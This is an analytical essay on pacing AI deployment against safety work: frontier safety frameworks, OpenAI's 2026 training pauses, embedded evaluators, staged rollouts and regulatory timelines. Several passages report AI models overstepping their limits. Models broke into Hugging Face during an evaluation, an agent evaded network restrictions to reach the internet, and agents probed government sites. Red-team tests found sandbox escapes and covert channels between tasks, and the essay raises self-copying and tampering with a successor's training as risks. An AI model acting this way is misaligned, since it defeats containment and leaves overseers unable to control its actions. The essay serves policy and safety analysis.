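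Many developers have published rules for themselves that should counter this pressure. According to Bengio and colleagues, in 2025 12 companies published or updated "frontier safety frameworks", which describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 such frameworks against 65 criteria and note that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account.

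Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes a promise to "halt further development" at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

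The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it will first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a danger that someone else had already created. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Brundage, writing in September 2025, found that Google DeepMind's policy also allowed for weaker safeguards if others weakened theirs.

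The reasoning behind these exceptions is sound for some risks. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, another company prevents little harm by withholding the same explanation. The reasoning is much weaker for faults specific to one model. If one company has released a badly tested medical adviser, a second company that does the same will mislead more patients.

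Each use of these exceptions could also make further use more likely. If developer A relaxes its rules because B did, C can point to both. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective slows this process but doesn't stop it, since a company can remain slightly stricter than its least careful rival even as that rival gets worse. The exceptions formally concern safeguards, not the length of testing, but a company that needs fewer safeguards also needs less time to build and check them.

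Developers keep revising their safety frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments" and OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. A month later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Commitments offer limited protection against competitive pressure if developers can revise them while competing, although a public revision at least warns everyone else.

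### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's response to a security incident in 2026 appeared to contradict the argument that rivalry keeps AI developers from slowing down. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them case by case. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it intended to release next. In mid-August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

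OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It also extended its monitoring, in which AI systems watch other AI systems and alert staff, and estimated that this takes about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. A job that needs 100 chips to run a model would need about 20 more to monitor it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a 20 percent burden on aspects of training, which is easy to misread as a fifth of all the company's computing.

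The second pause began after an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet on 20 September. The company's safety argument had assumed the agent could not do this. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run for good. It then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences again. OpenAI announced this wider pause around 25 September. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

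OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model, which it said on 7 August might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first the company had given at that level, and said the model needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic had been "deliberately more conservative" in June, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks.

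Developers can and do wait while rivals are close behind. This is consistent with the race argument, which is only that rivalry gives developers more to lose by waiting. After the break-in, OpenAI also had more to lose by not waiting, because another such incident would have hurt it far more than the first. Lawmakers and experts were already pressing the labs to slow down. OpenAI had faced the same rivals before July, when the danger was mostly theoretical, and had not stopped.

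The two training pauses lasted about 20 days in total, while OpenAI had been releasing a new GPT-5 version every two to three months. They delayed OpenAI by less than half the usual time between versions, and perhaps by much less, since other work continued. A harder test would be a pause that let a rival get a full generation ahead. Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its guardrails already prevent the behaviour that made OpenAI stop, and notes that neither company was halting development. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

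The safety window starts when a capability arrives, so a company that pauses training for two weeks delays the start of the window without lengthening it. The pause improves safety only through work that remains useful afterwards, such as the better monitoring and isolation that OpenAI built during its pauses. When OpenAI holds back a finished model like Astra, it does lengthen the window, because the capability already exists and the public doesn't yet have it.

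### Earlier checks and resident evaluators

OpenAI has also changed when it checks its models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that AI is hard to document as rigorously. By November, the company required one review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff and another before release to customers.

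Outside evaluators are also getting involved earlier. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, therefore wants "embedded" evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

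In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for embedded evaluators as a first step towards pacing development, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

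Two of OpenAI's agreements have published durations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and ask whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and manipulation. The UK's AI Security Institute already had an arrangement with OpenAI, not tied to any launch, to test safeguards against biological misuse.

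Four months is much longer than the few days some testers had with o3. More important, the evaluators' time no longer depends on the launch date, so a rival's announcement is less likely to shorten it. The Covid-19 vaccine trials similarly gained time by overlapping their stages. A developer can collect more evidence without waiting longer by starting during training.

Tests of an unfinished model may miss faults that later training introduces, so someone still has to test the version that customers will get. The company may also release the model even after evaluators find a serious problem. Apollo itself warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

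Evaluators' access is already in dispute. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the agreements and their choice of partners but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. On 4 December, EconoTimes (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. OpenAI did let Apollo publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers can at least discount the results accordingly.

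Most of these changes move checks earlier and add to the evidence. They leave more time for safety work only where someone can stop a model from moving to the next stage. OpenAI's stage reviews seem to allow this, but the company runs them itself, and they are too new to have been tested by a rival's launch that OpenAI badly wanted to answer.

### When the developer is the first user

Some people object that the pace of customer adoption doesn't show how much time there is to address the most serious risks. An AI developer's researchers can use a new model to write code within days of training it, so the deployment lag inside the company is close to zero, even if hospitals and banks take years to adopt it. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks of losing control over AI arise during this internal use, long before release. For example, a model might start running copies of itself within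 the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation of the models, which shows that the exposure can begin even before staff use a model for work. A model that can attack computer systems could do harm during any test unless the test environment can contain it. The worked example above leaves out this risk, so more testing always makes things safer there, as it normally does in practice. A developer whose test environment isn't secure enough may have to delay tests to make them safe. Members of OpenAI's technical staff said in August that the company was slowing down testing while it improved its security.

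Outside rules and OpenAI's own monitoring did not fully cover models before release. Before the summer, OpenAI monitored staff use of coding agents and its largest training runs, but not every training or test run in which a model had tools. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, applies to released models and only in some cases to internal ones. The Future of Life Institute told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before the whole company starts using a model.

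OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gives some idea of how hard containment is. Before resuming training, the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be separate. Because OpenAI looked for these weaknesses before resuming training, it had the chance to fix them. A company in more of a hurry could have skipped this testing without anyone outside knowing.

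These risks are real, but internal use also has advantages. The developer knows who is using the model and can withdraw it at once. OpenAI says it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Employees who use a model for months before release also find faults that laboratory tests miss. Internal use can therefore serve as the first step of a staged rollout, if someone records the failures and the company is willing to act on them.

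Whether slow adoption by customers buys time depends on how the harm comes about.

| Risk | When exposure begins | Does slow adoption by customers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions about patients, borrowers or benefit claimants | When organisations rely on the system | Yes |
| Staff lose the skills they need to overrule it | After months or years of reliance | Yes |
| One fault disrupts many organisations at once | When many depend on the same model | Yes |
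| A few people misuse the model for attacks | When they get access | Very little |
| A rival or foreign state steals the model | When the model exists | No |
| The model escapes control in training, testing or staff use | During development | No |

Theft belongs near the bottom of the table because it doesn't depend on customers adopting the model. Brundage cites RAND researchers who judged that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers, and a stolen model may end up with people who remove its safeguards. Releasing a model can worsen the risks in the lower half of the table by giving more people access to it, but a ten-year delay in adoption by hospitals would not prevent those risks.

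For the risks in the upper half, slow adoption may partly make up for testing time lost to a hurried release. If customers take two years to come to rely on a model, the developer can keep testing it after release and correct faults while few people depend on it. For the risks in the lower half, slow adoption adds no time, and the only time available is what the developer sets aside before it trains, tests or shares the model.

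## Rules that tie the pace of rollout to evidence

A developer, hospital or regulator can reserve time for safety work before a rush begins by doing some of the work early or by limiting how fast use may grow. The fifth premise of the safety window argument is that nobody can do all of the missing work in advance. If that is wrong, good preparation would make it unnecessary to slow a rollout.

### Tests and incident plans prepared in advance

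A hospital can decide in a quiet year which past cases it will use to test any new AI system, what error rate it will accept, and who may switch the system off. When there is a rush to adopt a system, the hospital only has to run the test. Doctors had prepared for a pandemic in much the same way. In the years after the 2009 flu pandemic, an international research network wrote a study plan for patients with any serious new infection. British hospitals activated it in January 2020 and had recorded more than 20,000 Covid-19 patients by 19 April. In the same weeks, other researchers were building prediction models that reviewers advised doctors not to use.

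Preparation takes staff time, and some of it is wasted if the system that arrives is not the one people expected. It also requires knowing what to test. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the tests needed for the most powerful models don't exist yet, and that nobody can say how much testing would show such a model to be safe. This matters less for tasks with checkable answers. For example, a benefits agency can test any new fraud detector on cases its staff have already decided.

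An incident plan that relies on going back to manual processing is useless if the agency has dismissed the people who did that work, and a firm that adopts AI to save money in a slump is likely to do so. The plan works only if someone pays to keep enough experienced staff.

Much of the evidence can be prepared early, but not the evidence that depends on the final version of a system or on what people do once they rely on it. Collecting that evidence requires users, so the practical question is how many people should get access at a time.

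### Staged rollout

A staged rollout can limit what a system does as well as how many people use it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to roll out changes that AI agents propose to themselves. The developer freezes a proposed change and tests it offline. If it passes, the changed agent handles some requests for some users, with a limited set of tools and a cap on how often it can use them. The developer sets the pass criteria beforehand. If the changed agent fails, the previous version replaces it. If the agent changes again during the trial, the new version normally has to start over.

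*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) proposes a similar rule for companies. A project may expand only if it passes tests of both risk and value at the larger scale, so good results in one department would not be enough to justify expanding to ten.

These are designs, but California has run a staged rollout of driverless cars for years. Companies need separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to offer a commercial service. In August 2023 the state allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. After several collisions that month, Cruise halved its fleet at the request of the Department of Motor Vehicles. In October one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had already been hit by another vehicle. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. At the time, the company had only a few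 hundred driverless cars on the road.

Going back to an earlier version does not undo what a system has already done. If an agent has sent payments or deleted records, someone has to reverse each action separately, if that is possible. Limits on an agent's permissions are therefore at least as important as limits on the number of users.

Users can also get around the limits. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications services. These organisations are heavily regulated and cautious about formally adopting AI, yet at 26 of them staff used AI tools without approval. One leader put the share at 80 or 90 percent. The practice continued after employers supplied approved tools. The researchers found only people consulting chatbots. They found no agents running equipment and no major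 incidents. The one operator that had seen no unapproved use attributed this to blocking such tools early and comprehensively.

### How many uses a stage needs

Suppose a serious failure occurs once in 100,000 uses. The chance of seeing at least one in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*,

which reaches 95 percent at about 300,000 uses. As a rule of thumb, testers need three times as many uses as there are uses per failure.

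Suppose each person uses the system ten times a week, the number of users rises tenfold at each stage, and each stage lasts four weeks. Suppose also that the developer needs two weeks to recognise a failure and halt the system.

| Users | Uses in four weeks | Chance of at least one failure | Further failures before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 33% | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 400,000 | 98% | 2 |
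| 100,000 | 4 million | Almost 100% | 20 |
| 1 million | 40 million | Almost 100% | 200 |

The stage with 1,000 users has one chance in three of finding the fault. If it misses, the next stage will almost certainly reveal the fault, with about three failures, including the first. Skipping that stage and going straight to 100,000 users would cause about 21. Since the smallest stage might find the fault first, skipping the next one causes about 12 more failures on average, and it saves four weeks. (This ignores failures that happen just before a stage ends.) If the smallest stage misses the fault, going straight from 1,000 users to a million would cause about 200 failures.

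A rollout stage without failures is only limited evidence that a larger stage will be safe. After 300,000 clean uses, the developer can be 95 percent confident that failures are rarer than one in 100,000. But if a million people then use the system an average of ten times a week, a failure rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 100 failures a week.

A stricter developer might want to be 95 percent sure that the next stage will bring no more than one failure a week. If people use the system 100,000 times a week now and would use it a million times a week at the next stage, the developer needs three million uses without a failure, which takes 30 weeks. Each later tenfold increase takes just as long, because evidence comes in faster with more users but the required failure rate falls just as quickly. Smaller steps save time. Doubling the number of users takes six weeks per step,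 so a tenfold increase would take about 20 weeks.

At a diffusion speed of 2, which would count as a burst, adoption takes about 77 weeks to rise from 5 to 50 percent, also a tenfold increase, so there would be time for a 30-week check. Frequent releases are a greater difficulty. OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5 every two to three months, and if each version had to restart the check, none would finish before the next one came out. A regulator could require hospitals to stay on one version for their riskiest uses, or accept evidence from an earlier version when the changes are small. It could also tolerate ten failures a week, which would shorten the check to three weeks.

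These figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If staff notice only half, the developer needs 600,000 uses instead of 300,000. If the failure arises only in a task that no early user has, no amount of use by that group will reveal it. The first thousand users should therefore include people with unusual and difficult cases, who rarely volunteer.

### Duties that begin at a level of adoption

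Most laws take effect on a date chosen years earlier, before anyone knows how widely the technology will be used by then. A law could instead let measured use trigger its duties. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes this for robots and other machines that combine AI with physical action. In Liu's example, a warehouse operator would face a review if its autonomous systems' operating hours rose by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10 percent. Another trigger would be one platform controlling more than half of a region's automated capacity.

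Liu offers these thresholds as illustrations and has not tested them. Most of the proposed responses, such as early notice to workers and retraining, concern jobs, but a rule could use the same thresholds to require an independent safety test.

American bank regulation shows how such a rule can fail when growth is fast. Banks with more than $100 billion in assets face closer supervision. Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. But regulators averaged assets over four quarters and then allowed a transition period, so the bank would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024. It collapsed in March 2023. Congress had also relaxed the size thresholds in 2018, after lobbying by banks.

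The longer it takes to put a duty into force after its trigger is reached, the lower the trigger has to be. Suppose a regulator wants hospitals to have independent monitoring by the time 10 percent of them use a system, and needs a year to put the duty into force. At a diffusion speed of 0.5, the trigger has to be about 6 percent. At a speed of 2, it has to be 1.5 percent. At that level there are few adopters to count, and a burst of adoption is hard to tell from noise. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by writing the duties in advance to shorten the delay.

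Low thresholds burden technologies that never become common. Liu would scale the duties to the size and risk of each deployment so that a small experiment does not face the same burden as a national rollout. Companies may also split deployments or redefine "use" to stay below a threshold, so Liu wants outsiders to check the usage records.

### Public reports of deployments

A trigger depends on regulators knowing who uses which AI systems, but the Census Bureau has asked American firms its detailed questions about AI only twice. Liu would require large users and suppliers in exposed sectors to report the system and model version, its provider, the site, the tasks affected, the hours of operation, and changes to the work and workforce. Regulators would publish totals and protect commercial details.

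American crash reporting shows why such reports should include hours or miles of use. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but its figures do not include miles driven, so a company with twice as many crashes as another may be less safe or may just have more cars on the road. Companies can also leave out damaging facts. Cruise's early reports of one crash did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the agency later fined the company $1.5 million.

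Developers need to report serious incidents faster than they report deployments. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online post about the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, notes that it gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill. In the worked example with a million users, about 43 failures would occur in 72 hours and 214 in 15 days. Three of the four reporting triggers in the July version did not require harm, so regulators would also have learned of near misses.

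Customer reports would not cover a developer's use of its own models. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request developers' figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of work completed without human review.

### Reserve staff for regulators

Rules that tie rollout to evidence need staff to read the reports and carry out the tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that a required check before release binds only as far as the responsible agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, has the staff and tools to keep up. A permanent team might manage to watch the roughly five leading developers. Watching thousands of hospitals or banks is harder, because the work peaks when adoption is fastest.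 If adoption follows a logistic curve, the largest share of users that can adopt in a year is about a quarter of the diffusion speed. In a country with 5,000 hospitals, inspectors would face at most about 625 new adopters a year at a speed of 0.5, but 2,500 at a speed of 2.

A regulator could train reservists and call them up when adoption accelerates, rather than permanently employ four times as many inspectors. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency does this for disasters, but its reserve was too small for the hurricanes of 2017. That October, 54 percent of its deployed staff lacked the agency's qualification for the jobs they were doing.

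An AI reserve would have to pay its members a retainer and retrain them as models change. It would also have trouble calling them up, because many people who can test an AI system work for the companies that build or adopt such systems, and those companies would need them most during a rush. Inspectors on loan from a bank also should not judge that bank's supplier. University staff and recently retired specialists would be easier to call up, though there are fewer of them.

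### Early access for defenders

These measures do little against a few people who use a model for attacks. To address that risk, developers can use the *adaptation buffer* to give defenders the model first. For example, they could give a model that finds software flaws to the maintainers of widely used programs some weeks before general release, so that the maintainers can repair the flaws before attackers look for them.

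Since 2008, Microsoft has similarly given selected security companies details of flaws in its products shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that they can update their own protection. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese company from the programme for leaking such information. A larger group of defenders can fix more software but is also more likely to include someone who leaks.

The developer has to check identities and monitor what the organisations given early access do with the model, while legitimate users outside the group wait. It makes sense to start with suppliers whose repairs protect many others, since a small water company may have nobody who could use the model. Even a large operator may waste its head start, because formal adoption can be slow by design, as it was at the organisations that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied. A rival's release of a comparable model ends the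 head start, whether or not the defenders have finished.

### Current rules and the speed of a burst

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three substantial bills on the most capable AI models, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

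Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. CAISI could also require developers to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

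The White House accord has much shorter deadlines. Six companies signed it in September 2026 and have since accepted the deadlines reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Two weeks before the accord, a coalition objected in a letter to the Senate that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. The letter was published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

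The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, border control and access to public services, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and in preparation by national authorities. Legislators rushed the postponement through so that it took effect six days before the original deadline.

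The table shows how far adoption could get before each rule applies. For both America and Europe, it starts from the recent American figure of 25 percent of firms in early December 2026. A speed of 0.6 continues the trend of summer 2026.

| Rule | Start | Adoption at a speed of 0.6 | Adoption at a speed of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord: outside auditor hired | 31 December 2026 | 26% | 28% |
| Accord: minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | 27% | 31% |
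| EU: stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 38% | 71% |
| EU: high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2028 | 47% | 90% |
| SAFE AI Act: most measures, if it became law in early February 2027 | August 2028 | 47% | 90% |

A burst that began now would be largely over before the stronger rules applied. However, the table counts every firm that uses AI at all, and only about one American firm in 800 had handed over a large number of tasks to AI by the winter of 2025–26. From that level, even a speed of 2 would raise that share to only about 3 percent by August 2028. The same laws could therefore still take effect before the uses that matter most become widespread.

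The European law has another gap. According to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually make theirs comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarified who qualifies for the exemption. Under the European Commission's original proposal, if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, later units of the same type and model were exempt too. A rush to deploy in 2027 could therefore leave many offices using exempt systems, and suppliers would have a reason to avoid major improvements.

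The American proposals and the accord mainly regulate developers. They could stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, but they would not require a new check before an insurer lets an approved model settle claims without review. The EU law does regulate some such uses, so its postponement matters more here than one might expect from the small number of affected companies.

Governments can also act without a new law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases using unspecified criteria. Such action can slow a release within days, but developers can't collect the evidence to meet criteria they don't know.

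### The benefits that delay withholds

Delaying a system's rollout also delays any benefits it would bring. An article in Lawfare argues that early rules favour large companies, which can best afford to comply, and that slower innovation deprives the public of new tools and cures.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital system would save 1,000 lives a year if it worked, but has a 20 percent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 2,000 people before anyone noticed. A 30-week trial that was certain to find the fault would prevent 400 deaths on average. But the delay would also lead to about 460 deaths, on average, that a working system would have prevented, so the trial would do more harm than good. If a larger trial found the same fault in three weeks, the delay would lead to only about 46. The objection is therefore much stronger against slow trials than against large, quick ones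 like those of the Covid-19 vaccines.

### Rules that officials suspend in a crisis

A crisis that triggers adoption may also persuade officials to lift the limits on rollout, as happened with remote medical visits and antibody tests in 2020. Lifting them is sometimes the right decision, and a rule that forbade it would probably not last.

Legislators can prepare for emergencies by writing an emergency version of a rule alongside the ordinary one. The emergency version could let a regulator shorten a stage or accept a higher failure rate, but not waive decision logging or the power to switch a system off. Each exception could expire after 90 days unless the regulator publishes the results. The FDA's minimum follow-up for the Covid-19 vaccines worked much like this. Such a rule protects better against haste than against loss of interest. The EU, for example, postponed its duties for high-risk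 AI systems without any emergency, because preparations were late.

### The case for early and gradual release

Some people think that holding models back is itself dangerous. OpenAI has long defended early releases for this reason, calling the practice "iterative deployment". Supporters argue that developers keep improving their models whether or not they release them, and that nobody can keep a capability private forever, so a long delay leaves the public facing a larger jump in capability. They also argue that people and institutions learn to handle AI mainly by using it, and that what they learn still applies to the next version. They conclude that it is better to release early and often, while the mistakes are small.

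If the length of tasks that AI can perform doubles about every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, it grows eightfold in 21 months. A developer that released nothing in that time would then present its users with the whole increase at once. The claim that secrecy cannot last also has support. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3, and they expect restrictions on capabilities to become less practical as the number of developers grows.

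Releases affect the pace of AI development. A release brings in revenue and gives rivals something to beat, as ChatGPT did in 2022, so releasing early may speed up the improvement that people have to adapt to.

Deploying a system does not guarantee that people will learn from its use, as the history of Epic's sepsis model shows. Lessons from one version can also become less useful when a new version gets new permissions.

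A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once people have downloaded them. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with access to the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards. An expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests that developers first publish research papers, then give access through their own servers, and release the weights last.

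The argument's biggest weakness is that it treats release as if it were adoption. Firms can have access to a model for years and hardly use it, which is how a *capability overhang* builds up. If a labour shortage then makes them hand whole departments over to AI, adoption will jump however gradually the developer released its models. Early release makes that jump safer only if some firms have already used the models for serious work and shared what went wrong.

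Early release and staged rollout are compatible, since a first stage with 1,000 users can begin as soon as laboratory tests allow. Their supporters disagree about whether the developer should have to show a result before each increase in users. At the rate METR estimated, a 30-week stage adds about one doubling to the gap between the newest private model and the one in public use. A three-week stage adds a tenth of that, a delay worth accepting to find a fault while 10,000 people use the system instead of a million.
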